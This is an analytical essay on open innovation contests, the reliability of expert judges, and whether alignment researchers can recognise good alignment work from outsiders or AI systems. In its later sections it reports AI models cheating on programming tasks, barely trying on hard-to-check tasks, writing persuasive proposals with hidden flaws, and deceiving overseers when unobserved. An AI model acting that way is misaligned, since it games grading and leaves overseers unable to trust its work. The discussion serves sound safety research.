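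Boudreau and colleagues tested the trade-off between effort and variety on 9,661 TopCoder contests covering 645 problems. TopCoder divides entrants into groups of up to 20, all working on the same problems for 75 minutes. Group sizes vary partly because some people sign up but don't appear, a choice they make before they know the problem or their rivals, so comparing larger and smaller groups is close to a natural experiment.

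Each extra competitor lowered a group's average score by about 4.6 points, where the typical average was 283. On problems that drew on a single field, such as geometry, each extra competitor also lowered the top score by about 5.5 points, but on problems that combined several fields, each one raised it by about 2.2 points. Single-field problems tend to have a standard approach. When a problem combines fields, competitors have to search for an approach, and a larger group does more searching.

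This supports opening up problems when nobody knows which approach will work. But the gain is small, and 99% of the groups had between 15 and 20 people, so the result is little evidence about going from a dozen solvers to thousands. Because software scored every entry, the study shows what extra entrants are worth only in contests where the seeker can reliably identify the best entry.

### Would a good enough judge do?

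People have long held successful contests without a decisive test. In 1418, the office in charge of building Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way to construct its dome, a problem that had been open for fifty years. Boudreau and colleagues recount that the organisers received more than a dozen designs, deliberated for over a year, and chose one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. Nobody could test a dome of that size before building it. Boudreau and Lakhani recommend contests for design and advertising, where taste decides the winner. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Open Innovation to Identify the Best Ideas* describes a contest that Harvard Medical School used to collect hypotheses about type 1 diabetes. Organisations that posted problems on InnoCentive judged many of their winning answers on paper.

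The arithmetic supports this objection. At r = 0.7, a judge choosing from 200 entries does about as well as a perfect judge choosing from 23, and the chosen entry may be far better than anything the seeker has in-house. So a contest doesn't need a decisive test if its judge is good enough for the size of the pool and the rarity of sound answers, and rarely makes the worst errors.

Some of the examples are weaker evidence than they look, however. Boudreau and Lakhani say that contests are especially effective when "you don't know in advance what a good solution will look like". Their example is the drug company Merck, which offered $40,000 for a method of predicting which chemical compounds were worth testing. Computer scientists won with machine-learning techniques that were new to Merck. Merck didn't know what the winning method would look like, but it had already tested the compounds in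 the data it released, so it could check predictions against real results.

Design contests have a different advantage, because the seeker's reaction is part of an entry's quality. A logo the seeker loves is, for the seeker's purposes, a good logo. This is why more entries always bring a better winner in Terwiesch and Xu's model of ideation projects. If the reactions varied instead because the judge made errors about a question with a right answer, all the entries in the model would be equally good. Picking the favourite would then gain nothing, and extra entrants would only reduce everyone's effort. Whether an AI system will do what people intend has a right answer, so the success of logo contests is a poor guide to contests on that question.

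Von Hippel and von Krogh (2016) make a more radical version of the objection in *Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”*, arguing that people can discover a need and its solution together, without first formulating a problem. If so, a seeker who insists on a criterion may miss good ideas that meet needs it hadn't thought of. Felin and Zenger (2016) replied in *Strategy, Problems, and a Theory for the Firm*, defending the view that firms create value by solving problems, with a theory guiding their search. But even if von Hippel and von Krogh are right that the seeker can skip the problem statement, someone must still recognise that the solution works.

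A panel can make up for weak judges if their errors are independent. If each judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, the average of ten judges' scores has a correlation of about 0.7. But if the judges share half of their error variance, the correlation is only 0.39, and adding more judges can't raise it above 0.41. Specialists who trained in the same field and read the same papers are likely to share many of their errors. A more varied panel might do better, as long as its members can understand the entries.

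In practice, a seeker also has to know how good its judges are, which means comparing their past scores with how the entries turned out. For a question with no present check, there are no outcomes to compare with, so the seeker can't tell whether its judges' r is 0.7, 0.3 or zero. Measuring how far the judges agree doesn't solve this. Two judges with r = 0.3 and independent errors would produce scores that correlate at only 0.09. A much stronger correlation could mean that their r is higher, or that they are making the same mistakes.

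## Do outsiders do as well when answers are hard to check?

In 2010, Harvard Medical School held an open contest for research questions about type 1 diabetes. Faculty members scored how promising each entry looked, and there was no decisive test at the end. The organisers hid the entrants' names and assigned entries to judges at random, so the contest gives unusually good evidence on how outsiders fare under expert judgment and how well that judging works.

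### A contest for research questions

Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani describe the contest, which they helped to design, in *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School* (2013). Its title was "What do we not know to cure Type 1 diabetes?" Entrants had to state a well-defined problem or hypothesis but didn't need a solution or the means to test one. Harvard's president emailed more than 40,000 staff and students, InnoCentive posted the challenge on its platform, and the invitation eventually reached over 250,000 people.

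Of the 779 people who opened the challenge, 163 (21%) submitted something, compared with about 4% for an average problem in Jeppesen and Lakhani's study. One likely reason is that nobody could test a research question at home and find that it didn't work. After the organisers removed duplicates and incomplete entries, 150 remained. About 9% of entrants said they knew the disease's problems intimately, 47% had some knowledge, and 42% were new to the field.

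Twelve entrants won $2,500 each. They included biomedical researchers, an endocrinologist (a hormone specialist), a human resources professional and a geologist who both had diabetes, a retired dentist whose relative had it, a biostatistician and a college senior. The judges didn't know who had written what, so the winners' credentials couldn't sway them. But Guinan and colleagues don't report how many winners came from each level of knowledge, so we can't tell whether outsiders won more or less often than specialists. "Outsider" is also a loose label here, because 46% of all entrants had type 1 diabetes or a relative or friend with it, and someone who manages the disease every day may know things about it that a laboratory scientist doesn't.

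The organisers then looked for researchers to work on the winning ideas. They grouped the ideas into five themes, and software matched these against the faculty's publications to find more than 1,000 people with relevant skills, many from outside diabetes research. The organisers emailed them about grants of $150,000, and 31 teams applied. This time a conventional panel, weighted towards diabetes specialists, chose which teams to fund. Five of the seven it chose had a leader or co-leader without a significant history in the field. At least 14 of the 31 applicant teams had a newcomer as principal investigator, so the specialists don't seem to have held inexperience in the field against them. However, these newcomers were very different from the dentist who won a prize for his question, because a Harvard faculty member led every team that applied.

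The seven teams were at work in 2013, and Guinan and colleagues report no findings from any of them. So the contest shows that outsiders can write hypotheses that medical faculty rate highly, but not that any of the hypotheses was right. The same research group also ran a contest with checkable answers. It offered programmers $6,000 for algorithms to solve a problem in computational biology and received more than 600 submissions of code in two weeks, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard researchers experiment with open innovation* (2013). Anyone can test an algorithm by running it on data, whereas the $150,000 grants were meant to pay only for preliminary results.

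Guinan and colleagues offer one measure that doesn't depend on the judges' opinions. A medical librarian assigned standard subject headings to the 150 entries, and the researchers compared these with random sets of 150 published articles on type 1 diabetes. The entries shared 208 headings with an average set of articles, while two sets of articles shared 306. The entrants were therefore asking about different things from the specialists, which was one of the contest's aims. But the lower overlap doesn't show that their ideas were good, because bad ideas would also have little in common with the literature.

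### How 142 experts scored the same entries

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, analysed the judging of a call for proposals on "endocrine-related disease" at an unnamed medical school. It had 150 proposals, 142 judges and 2,130 scores, the same as the diabetes contest, and three of the four authors are the same. The two papers almost certainly cover the same event, so they should count as one body of evidence.

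Each judge scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, and each proposal received about 14 scores. The judges disagreed a lot. Differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, which implies that two judges' scores for the same proposal correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.25. Averages of 14 scores are much steadier than single scores, and a second panel of the same size would probably produce averages that correlated with the first panel's at about 0.8.

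Guinan and colleagues divided the judges into six groups by seniority and closeness to diabetes, and found that only four entries appeared in the top 10% of any two groups. Chance alone could produce much of that mismatch, because each group had about 24 people who scored 15 entries each, which gave each entry only two or three scores per group. Their simulation of an ordinary grant panel is more informative. Three randomly chosen judges, funding a tenth of the entries, would have picked the entry ranked fifth by the full panel only 56% of the time. Outsiders and specialists with good ideas could easily lose in such a system.

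Boudreau and colleagues tested whether the disagreement had a pattern by measuring how closely each proposal's subject headings matched those of the judge's own publications. Judges gave lower scores to proposals near their own field, with a gap of about one point out of ten between the closest and most distant pairings. Proposals were assigned to judges at random, so the distance itself must have caused the difference. When the researchers ranked the proposals using only the judges closest to each, the average proposal moved 32 places from its rank among all the judges. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by 50 places on average, so the choice of judges mattered a great deal.

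The authors considered whether judges were marking down rivals, but judges weren't especially hard on proposals that were both close to their own work and highly novel. Distant judges also didn't seem to be merely less sure, since their scores weren't more scattered. The authors conclude that specialists notice more flaws. This is plausible, and it would mean that an outsider can benefit when the judges know little about the field the idea comes from. But the evidence is indirect because nobody knows which proposals were actually good, and specialists might also be exaggerating small defects.

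In the same paper, highly novel proposals scored lower, which looks worse for outsiders. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points below the least novel, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the drop. Novelty was measured as the share of a proposal's pairs of subject headings that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Choosing judges from further away did not reduce the penalty.

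This result is weaker than the one about distance. The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, so they relied on statistical controls for the proposal author's record, the topic and the format. They had these controls only for entries from inside the university. The 689 scores in that analysis must come from about 50 proposals, which is few for an estimate with so many controls. Across the whole dataset, the simple correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, practically zero. The researchers also accept that highly novel proposals may really be worse on average. Novelty also doesn't identify outsiders, because a specialist can combine two subjects for the first time and a dentist can propose something that diabetes researchers tried long ago.

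The researchers' view of the judging seems to have changed between the papers. In 2013, Guinan and colleagues credited the large, mixed panel with finding proposals that a traditional review might have missed. In 2016, Boudreau and colleagues warned that less expert judges can't see what experts see, and that it isn't clear whether averaging the scores of more such judges solves this.

### Suggestions that get no attention

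The Harvard judges had to read what they received, but most organisations can ignore a suggestion. *Distant search, narrow attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015), a study of 922 organisations, found that a large pool of suggestions pushed organisations towards familiar ones. It also found that distance itself lowered a suggestion's chance of getting attention, with separate negative effects for what the paper calls content, structural and personal distance.

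The study measures attention, so it shows that organisations pass over distant suggestions but not whether those suggestions were any good. If most of them were useless, an organisation short of time might reasonably start with the familiar ones. How much it loses by doing so depends on how many good ideas it never reads, and it has no way to count them.

### Skill needs feedback

Outsiders bring skills from their own fields, and they need to know whether those skills still work where nobody can tell them they are wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his studying people who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when experts' judgment deserves trust, but they reached the same answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein,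 2009).

They argue that reliable intuition needs two things. The environment must contain stable relationships between the cues people see and what happens next, and people must have enough practice to learn them, with rapid and clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect infections before blood tests came back positive, using signs some of which weren't in the medical literature. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

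Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor with a gift for spotting patients who were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Something milder could happen in a research field where colleagues' approval is the only feedback, because newcomers would quickly learn what their colleagues admire, whether or not it was true. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars without predicting anything.

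How well experts perform depends on the task as well as the person. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) pointed out that some researchers had found experts impressive and others had found them poor because they had studied different tasks. In Kahneman and Klein's summary of his lists, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud.

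Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. People who move from checkable problems to uncheckable ones may therefore remain confident even if their skill doesn't carry over. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Some people who work on alignment have a similar worry about acclaimed scientists who enter their field.

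The warning applies to intuitive judgment, but outsiders can also bring methods and results. The crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem brought a technique, and crystals behave the same way whatever field the question comes from. A mathematician's proof is equally valid in a new field. An outsider's sense of which questions are worth asking, or of whether an answer is good enough, may not carry over, because it came from feedback in the old field.

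Insiders in a field without feedback have the same difficulty. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting events far in the future. In one sense this is the best evidence that outsiders do as well when answers are hard to check. But they did as well because the specialists did badly, which would be an odd reason to rely on either group.

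Statistical rules often do better than people in such conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between rules and human judges, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 and the humans in 8, with no difference in the rest. But building such a rule requires past cases with known outcomes, which an uncheckable field doesn't have.

A contest could remove some of the noise in its judges' scores, without any outcome data, by building a simple formula that imitates each judge. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg did this for 29 clinicians, using the diagnoses they had made from the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same profile. But a formula would keep any error that a judge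 made consistently, and Goldberg could tell that his formulas were more accurate only because he had independent diagnoses to compare them with.

### Newcomers in young sciences

The case for outsiders is stronger in a field whose methods are not yet settled. Specialists have less of a head start, and they may all have learned the same mistake. Boudreau and colleagues draw on theories of expertise that support this, in which experts' mental maps are "brittle" when applied to new territory.

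Before the germ theory, for example, many doctors blamed epidemics on bad air, and some of the people who proved them wrong were outsiders. In a 1960 study of innovation in medicine, the sociologist Joseph Ben-David traced both bacteriology and psychoanalysis to people who applied the methods of one occupation to the problems of another. Louis Pasteur was a chemist. Robert Koch was a country doctor, working far from the leading universities, when he showed in 1876 that bacteria cause anthrax.

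Both men could test their claims. Koch grew the anthrax bacillus outside the body and gave healthy mice the disease with it. In 1881, Pasteur vaccinated 24 sheep in front of witnesses, left 24 others unvaccinated, and infected them all with anthrax. Two days later the vaccinated sheep were alive and nearly all the others were dead. A farmer could understand the result without knowing any chemistry. Psychoanalysis had no trial like this. Sigmund Freud, who had trained as a neurologist, had ideas at least as new as Pasteur's, but psychologists still argue about which were right.

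Molecular biology also owes a lot to newcomers. In 1972 the sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied the phage group, scientists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria and helped found the new field. Max Delbrück, one of its leaders, had been a theoretical physicist. In 1943 he and Salvador Luria asked whether bacteria become resistant to a virus through contact with it, or whether a few are already resistant through random mutation. If contact caused the resistance, similar cultures should contain similar numbers of resistant bacteria, apart from ordinary chance variation. If the mutations happened earlier, an occasional culture would have had one near the start of its growth and would contain a huge number of resistant descendants. Luria and Delbrück counted the colonies, and the numbers varied far too much for contact to explain the resistance.

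Delbrück had also hoped that studying life would reveal new laws of physics, and it never did. His training helped him design an experiment that could settle a question, but it didn't make his wider expectations right.

In these histories, newcomers succeeded where methods were unsettled but tests were quick. A young field is easy to confuse with an uncheckable one, because both lack agreed answers. Alignment is young enough that its insiders have no long tradition to defend, which is a good reason to welcome newcomers to the parts that have experiments. But we can't learn from the history of bacteriology or phage research how newcomers do in the parts without experiments. The examples also come from people looking back at successes, and nobody has a list of the chemists and physicists who entered biology at the same time and achieved nothing.

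A different argument for outsiders is that writing a problem down can make it harder to solve. Von Hippel and von Krogh, in *Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”*, argue that any statement of a problem leaves things out. They cite two factory machines that engineers built to a fixed specification. Both failed repeatedly in use, mostly because the specification lacked information about factory conditions. Outside solvers who see only a contest statement face the same danger. People who notice a need and its solution together avoid it. For example, Bernard Sadow was dragging heavy suitcases through an airport in 1970 when he saw a worker rolling a machine on a wheeled skid. He attached casters to a suitcase, pulled it with a strap, and found that it worked.

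The authors say they have only illustrative examples of the process. Sadow wasn't quite an outsider, since he worked for a luggage company. He succeeded without a problem statement, but he could test his idea in a few seconds.

### Who was wrong, the outsiders or the judges?

None of the contest studies shows that outsiders give worse answers to questions that are hard to check, because neither the Harvard researchers nor Piezunka and Dahlander found out which answers were right. For the same reason, the studies don't show that judges rejected good outside ideas in particular. They do show that judges are unreliable. When two experts give the same proposal very different scores for impact, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the proposal is worth. But that unreliability harms good proposals from insiders too.

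Outsiders have been both right and wrong on questions that were hard to check at the time but were settled later. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated how long the earth would have taken to cool and eventually put its age at 20 to 40 million years. Many geologists thought that rocks and fossils needed far more time, and radioactive dating later proved them right, giving an age of about 4.5 billion years. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, who had trained as an astronomer and worked as a meteorologist, argued that the continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because the forces he proposed were much too weak. They were right about the forces, but evidence from the ocean floor persuaded them in the 1960s that the continents do move.

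Kelvin was an outsider who was clearly wrong, while Wegener was an outsider who was right but whose judges failed to recognise it. At the time, both were respected scientists whose arguments from another discipline did not convince most specialists. Critics had sensible objections to both, and it took about half a century for new measurements to settle each dispute.

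## Can people recognise a good alignment answer they could not have produced?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether they could tell a good answer from a bad one. Geologists had half a century to find out that Wegener was right about the continents, but alignment researchers may have to decide much sooner whether to rely on an answer. Much of their argument is about work that AI systems might do for them, but most of it also applies to work by people from other fields, because in both cases someone has to judge work they couldn't have done.

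Suppose a control engineer who has never worked on AI proposes a new way of training models to be honest. He claims it will keep working on systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Alignment researchers use it to train today's models, then run every test they have. The models cheat less on programming tasks, nobody can provoke them into lying, and no reviewer finds a flaw in the engineer's reasoning. The researchers still have to decide whether he has solved the problem or only found a method that passes their tests.

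### Yudkowsky's case against acclaimed outsiders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks almost nobody could recognise a good alignment answer they could not have produced. In point 38 of his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he claims that the AI safety field makes no real progress and has no "recognition function" to notice progress if it happened. He blames the way the field selects people. Almost everyone in it, he says, works on problems where they can appear to succeed, publish a paper and win funding, so another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

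In point 40 he gives three reasons why people who have proved themselves in fields with quick, clear feedback may disappoint in alignment. They may not do equally good work without that feedback. They chose a field where their talent would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And he thinks alignment work requires an ability he can't explain or teach, which they probably lack simply because it is rare. He concludes that a funder couldn't pay such people $5 million each and expect great alignment work. They wouldn't know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor the funder could tell good work from bad without him there to judge it.

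Kahneman and Klein's work on expertise supports the first reason, but the other two are based on Yudkowsky's own impressions. All three concern what a person is likely to produce, so they matter most to a funder choosing whom to pay in advance. Once the engineer has written up his method, the tests give the same results whether he is famous or unknown. Whether anyone can judge the finished method depends on point 38.

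Yudkowsky gives no measurements to support point 38. In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that experts disagree about which existing alignment work is good. But the Harvard judges also disagreed widely about diabetes, a field that has made progress, so disagreement alone doesn't show that nobody can recognise good work.

Yudkowsky thinks it is possible to recognise a good alignment answer, because he trusts his own judgment. That is little help to a funder, who would first have to recognise that Yudkowsky's judgment is better than that of the specialists who disagree with him. Nobody, including Yudkowsky, has a track record on systems beyond human oversight.

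His claim is too strong if it covers everything in the field. The researchers testing the engineer's method can see that it reduces cheating in the models they have, which is some progress, but they can't see whether it will hold up later. Suppose that one in ten methods like the engineer's would work on a far more capable system. If the other nine pass today's tests just as often, a method that passes still has only a one in ten chance of working on that system.

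### Paying for results afterwards

Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have better odds of contributing than a random person. He also says he would have more hope, though not significant hope, if funders kept credible promises to pay large sums for completed good work separate from advance payments to people who might produce it.

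InnoCentive's seekers already work the first way. Paying afterwards makes point 40 matter much less, because the funder no longer has to guess who will succeed. It also leaves time to gather evidence. A funder could promise the engineer his prize once the method had kept working through, say, three more generations of models, without needing to understand why it worked.

The promise is harder to keep for the systems that worry Yudkowsky most. In point 3 he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if that try fails, nobody survives to learn from it or withhold the prize. So on his view a retrospective prize could reward a method for its record on weaker systems, but could not confirm the engineer's full claim before people had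 to rely on it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Optimists about outside help often start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. Most of them believe that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, take far longer to solve than to check. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has pointed out that this claim covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

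Outside that class, checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers, such as 89 and 97, to get 8,633. A person who sees only 8,633 and wants to know whether it is the product of two primes has to find the factors. If the number is many hundreds of digits long, no known method would find them on an ordinary computer within a lifetime. Checking becomes easy if the person who made the number also sends the factors.

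A seeker can do the same with outsiders by asking for evidence as well as an answer. A mathematician can send a proof, and a chemist can send a sample. The engineer can send his results on current models, but nothing he can send would settle how his method behaves on a system nobody has built.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, defended the optimists' idea in an earlier exchange with Wentworth. He argued that people don't need to judge every possible answer, because they can turn down the ones that are hard to judge. For example, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and can't tell whether the one they get is tall enough, can ask for a taller one. Christiano also distinguished finding a flaw from confirming it. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one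 that someone has pointed out. He challenged Wentworth to produce a real security hole that experts would struggle to confirm even after being shown it.

Wentworth replied that he wouldn't expect anyone to notice such cases even if they were common, because a case that is hard to confirm is also hard to recognise as a counterexample. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure computer code, and at juries, who can't always tell which lawyer has found a real flaw in the other's argument. Christiano ended the exchange there. Neither of them had shown how common such cases are, and Wentworth's reply makes his own position difficult to support with examples, since he wouldn't expect anyone to notice them.

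Christiano's points do help reviewers judge the engineer's method. If the engineer's reasoning is too tangled to follow, the reviewers can send it back and ask for a simpler version, though they would lose some good methods that nobody can simplify. They can also invite other outsiders to attack the method. If one of them finds a situation in which the trained model lies, the reviewers can confirm it in minutes. But if nobody finds one, that doesn't confirm that the method is sound.

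### The properties nobody thinks to check

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Christiano to how hard checking is. He wrote that if he picked an object in his house at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. In the comments he gave the example of a badly placed screen. People bend their necks to see it without thinking, and when their necks hurt later, they take a while to work out why. Manufacturers make chairs comfortable because buyers can test that in the shop, but they have less reason to get right what buyers won't notice.

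He expects the same of outsourced alignment work, with workers satisfying the properties that are easy to check, which won't include everything that matters. He added that a single property is enough to block the whole plan if people need it to survive and can't check it. His candidates include whether a system would strategically deceive its overseers, whether it would build another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" would match ours in unfamiliar situations.

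This worry applies to the engineer's method. Each test covers something the testers already knew to look for, and a model that behaves honestly whenever it could be caught would pass them all.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments on the same post that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. Shah wrote that he and Christiano believe checking is easier than producing, whereas Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is easy. A refrigerator with hidden defects would count against their view only if building a better one were easier than noticing the defects. Christiano doesn't seem to have joined in. According to another commenter, he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after he went to work for the US government. Someone else, who called Wentworth's account of Christiano inaccurate, said that Christiano thinks it is hard to verify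 whether a person is good at their job. That would put him closer to Yudkowsky on hiring outsiders than one might expect.

Shah's distinction is correct, but an open call may not be worthwhile even if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Suppose a specialist needs 100 days to produce a sound answer and 5 days to check an entry. If fewer than one entry in twenty is sound, specialists will spend more than 100 days checking for each sound answer they find, and would do better to produce it themselves.

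Comparing the difficulty of checking an answer with the difficulty of producing it no longer helps when the specialists couldn't have produced the answer at all. Almost any check is easier than an impossible task, so the check should be judged by whether it can separate sound answers from unsound ones. On that question, Wentworth's examples are stronger evidence than Shah allows.

### Does a good idea convince people who hear it?

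Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, holds that checking work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), he points out that spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and that buyers can choose a phone they could never build. He accepts that cryptography has exceptions, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption.

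His next argument applies directly to human outsiders. If alignment ideas were as hard to evaluate as to come up with, anyone with a good one would struggle to convince others, and the field would have to wait for everybody to think of it independently. He finds this strange enough to be hopeful that it is false.

But people can understand an idea without knowing whether it is right. Wegener's critics understood his claim that the continents moved and still rejected it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that if we got hold of a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So he too thinks that people could use answers they couldn't have produced. But they would trust the textbook because they knew its ideas had worked. They would find the same ideas much less convincing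 if a control engineer sent them in without that evidence.

Leike also raises the main danger himself. An AI system rewarded for convincing proposals may learn to write ones that look good but contain a flaw its judges can't find. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes something close to this. Its author expects that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training causes most of the misbehaviour in current models, and reports that the models seem barely to try on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual writing. That is one observer's impression, but it agrees with Yudkowsky's complaint that human researchers drift towards work where they can appear to succeed.

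A human outsider is less worrying than an AI system in one way, because it is easier to get evidence that a human is honestly trying to do good research. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. People often have good evidence about a human colleague's honesty, and this makes up for some of what they can't check in the work itself.

An anonymous contest discards evidence about the author. On InnoCentive that did little harm, because the organisations that posted problems could judge a chemical solution without knowing who proposed it. In alignment, reviewers who can't fully check a proposal might reasonably ask how its author reached it, what else he tried, and whether he reported the failures, without asking where he studied.

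### How much must the judge know?

Kings and presidents have bought answers whose individual steps they could not have judged. In the comments on Wentworth (2023), *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the commenter DirectedEvolution pointed out that John F. Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon and brought them home, without needing to understand rockets. The same commenter proposed that a non-expert can outsource a project if a non-expert can easily see whether the whole project has succeeded, someone can publicly offer a believable and large enough reward, and a group of experts exists that could do the work.

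Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, could offer money and status as rewards, but there was no standard way at the time to tell which treatments worked. A vaccine was achievable, as Edward Jenner showed two decades later. DirectedEvolution thought that alignment as a whole is in the same position now, whether people or AI systems do the work.

Wentworth agreed with most of this. He had argued that outsourcing usually works where the client could have done the job, or where the product is so standard that other experts keep its makers honest. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired a developer to write an app for tracking customers and got a slow, buggy one. The uncle could see that it was bad, but he couldn't pick out a competent developer beforehand and didn't have the money to keep trying. That is a problem with paying in advance, so the example fits Yudkowsky's point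 40 better than his point 38.

Wentworth added that as clients understand alignment better, they can verify more of the work that others do for them. He doesn't think hiring someone else to design the checks can replace that understanding, because clients would then have to judge the checks.

Judges can recognise a good outside answer that they could not have produced. The toxicologists who accepted a crystallographer's answer hadn't thought of her method, but they knew their own problem well enough to see that she had solved it. Alignment reviewers need a comparable grasp of what a solution has to do, and they have that for only some questions.

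### Sorting alignment questions by how people can evaluate them

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some work they only have to watch a number improve, such as the rate at which a model cheats. In most of the natural sciences, researchers must also judge whether an experiment was a good one and what its results mean. They still have a strong record of reaching agreement, which he attributes to experiments and, in mathematics and related fields, to formal methods such as proof. He uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, including philosophy, futurism and some political debate. People make progress in these areas, he says, but they also disagree widely and for a long time.

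He finds all of these in alignment. The table gives one question for each of the three kinds of evidence.

| Alignment question | How people can evaluate an answer | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Does the engineer's method reduce cheating in today's models? | Experiment | Whether cheating falls, and whether it stays low on new tests |
| Can a judge with little computing power get right answers to hard questions by listening to two ideal debaters? | Formal proof | Whether the claim is true of the idealised judge and debaters |
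| Does our list of the ways a system could fail, once it is more capable than its overseers, leave any out? | Argument | Whether specialists find the reasoning convincing |

Outsiders can already win recognition on the question about cheating. If an unknown engineer finds a method that halves the rate at which models cheat, any laboratory can reproduce the result. Reviewers may argue about whether the models have become more honest or only better at hiding their cheating, but they can design further experiments to find out.

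In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides in a debate play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger than NP. Any competent mathematician can check the proof, whoever wrote it. But the theorem assumes ideal debaters, and the paper proposed debate as a way for people to oversee real AI systems. When it appeared, people could assess that proposal only by argument, which is why Carlsmith lists the paper as an example of conceptual research.

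An outsider could do excellent work on the list of possible failures by describing a danger that no specialist had considered. Christiano's asymmetry helps here, since people may quickly see that a danger is plausible once someone has described it. But specialists couldn't confirm an outsider's claim that the list was complete. The engineer's full claim depends on a complete list, because people can't know that a training method will work on future systems unless they know what could go wrong in them.

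Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, although it was a conceptual advance, because people could test its predictions. Questions can also move between his categories. Some questions about deceptive AI systems were matters of argument until models became capable enough for experiments. An outsider who proposes a good idea before anyone can test it may therefore have to wait for recognition. Carlsmith expects that a safe superintelligence will eventually require some research that nobody can test in advance, though he is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI researchers without much of it.

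Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* how far his colleagues have moved questions into the testable group. They measure a model's alignment by having one AI system try to provoke it into misbehaving and another judge the transcripts. He calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. They also have measures for several methods of supervising capable models with weaker supervisors. They spent much of 2025 on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", where success is difficult to define, but made little progress, and he doesn't know why.

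He also says that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what their models produce. He expects this to hold for an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do, since that is the researchers' own field. By the same reasoning, specialists should be able to follow a paper by a human outsider. I would credit the engineer with no more than that, though, because his claim is about systems whose output people can't follow.

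### What would change their minds

In the 2023 talk, Leike described a trial that could measure part of what Yudkowsky calls a recognition function. Experimenters add a deliberate flaw to a copy of a real piece of work, show each evaluator only one of the two versions, and see whether the evaluator can find the flaw. His group had used planted flaws in an experiment on text summaries, where people found more flaws when they could read criticisms written by a model.

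Someone could run the same trial on alignment proposals, including those from outsiders. If reviewers reliably found the planted flaws, Yudkowsky would have reason to withdraw his claim that the field can't tell good work from bad. If they did no better than chance on flaws the experimenters considered fatal, Leike would have reason to doubt that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do. Leike concedes that planted flaws can be too easy to find, and experimenters can only plant the kinds they know about.

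Wentworth's claim about hidden defects can also be tested. He calls it "very testable" but says testing it would take a lot of work, because it makes weak predictions about many things and each one needs a thorough investigation. In alignment, an auditor could pick admired results at random and spend months trying to break each one. Wentworth should become more confident in the field's judgment if most survived, and the optimists should become less confident if most had serious defects that reviewers had missed.

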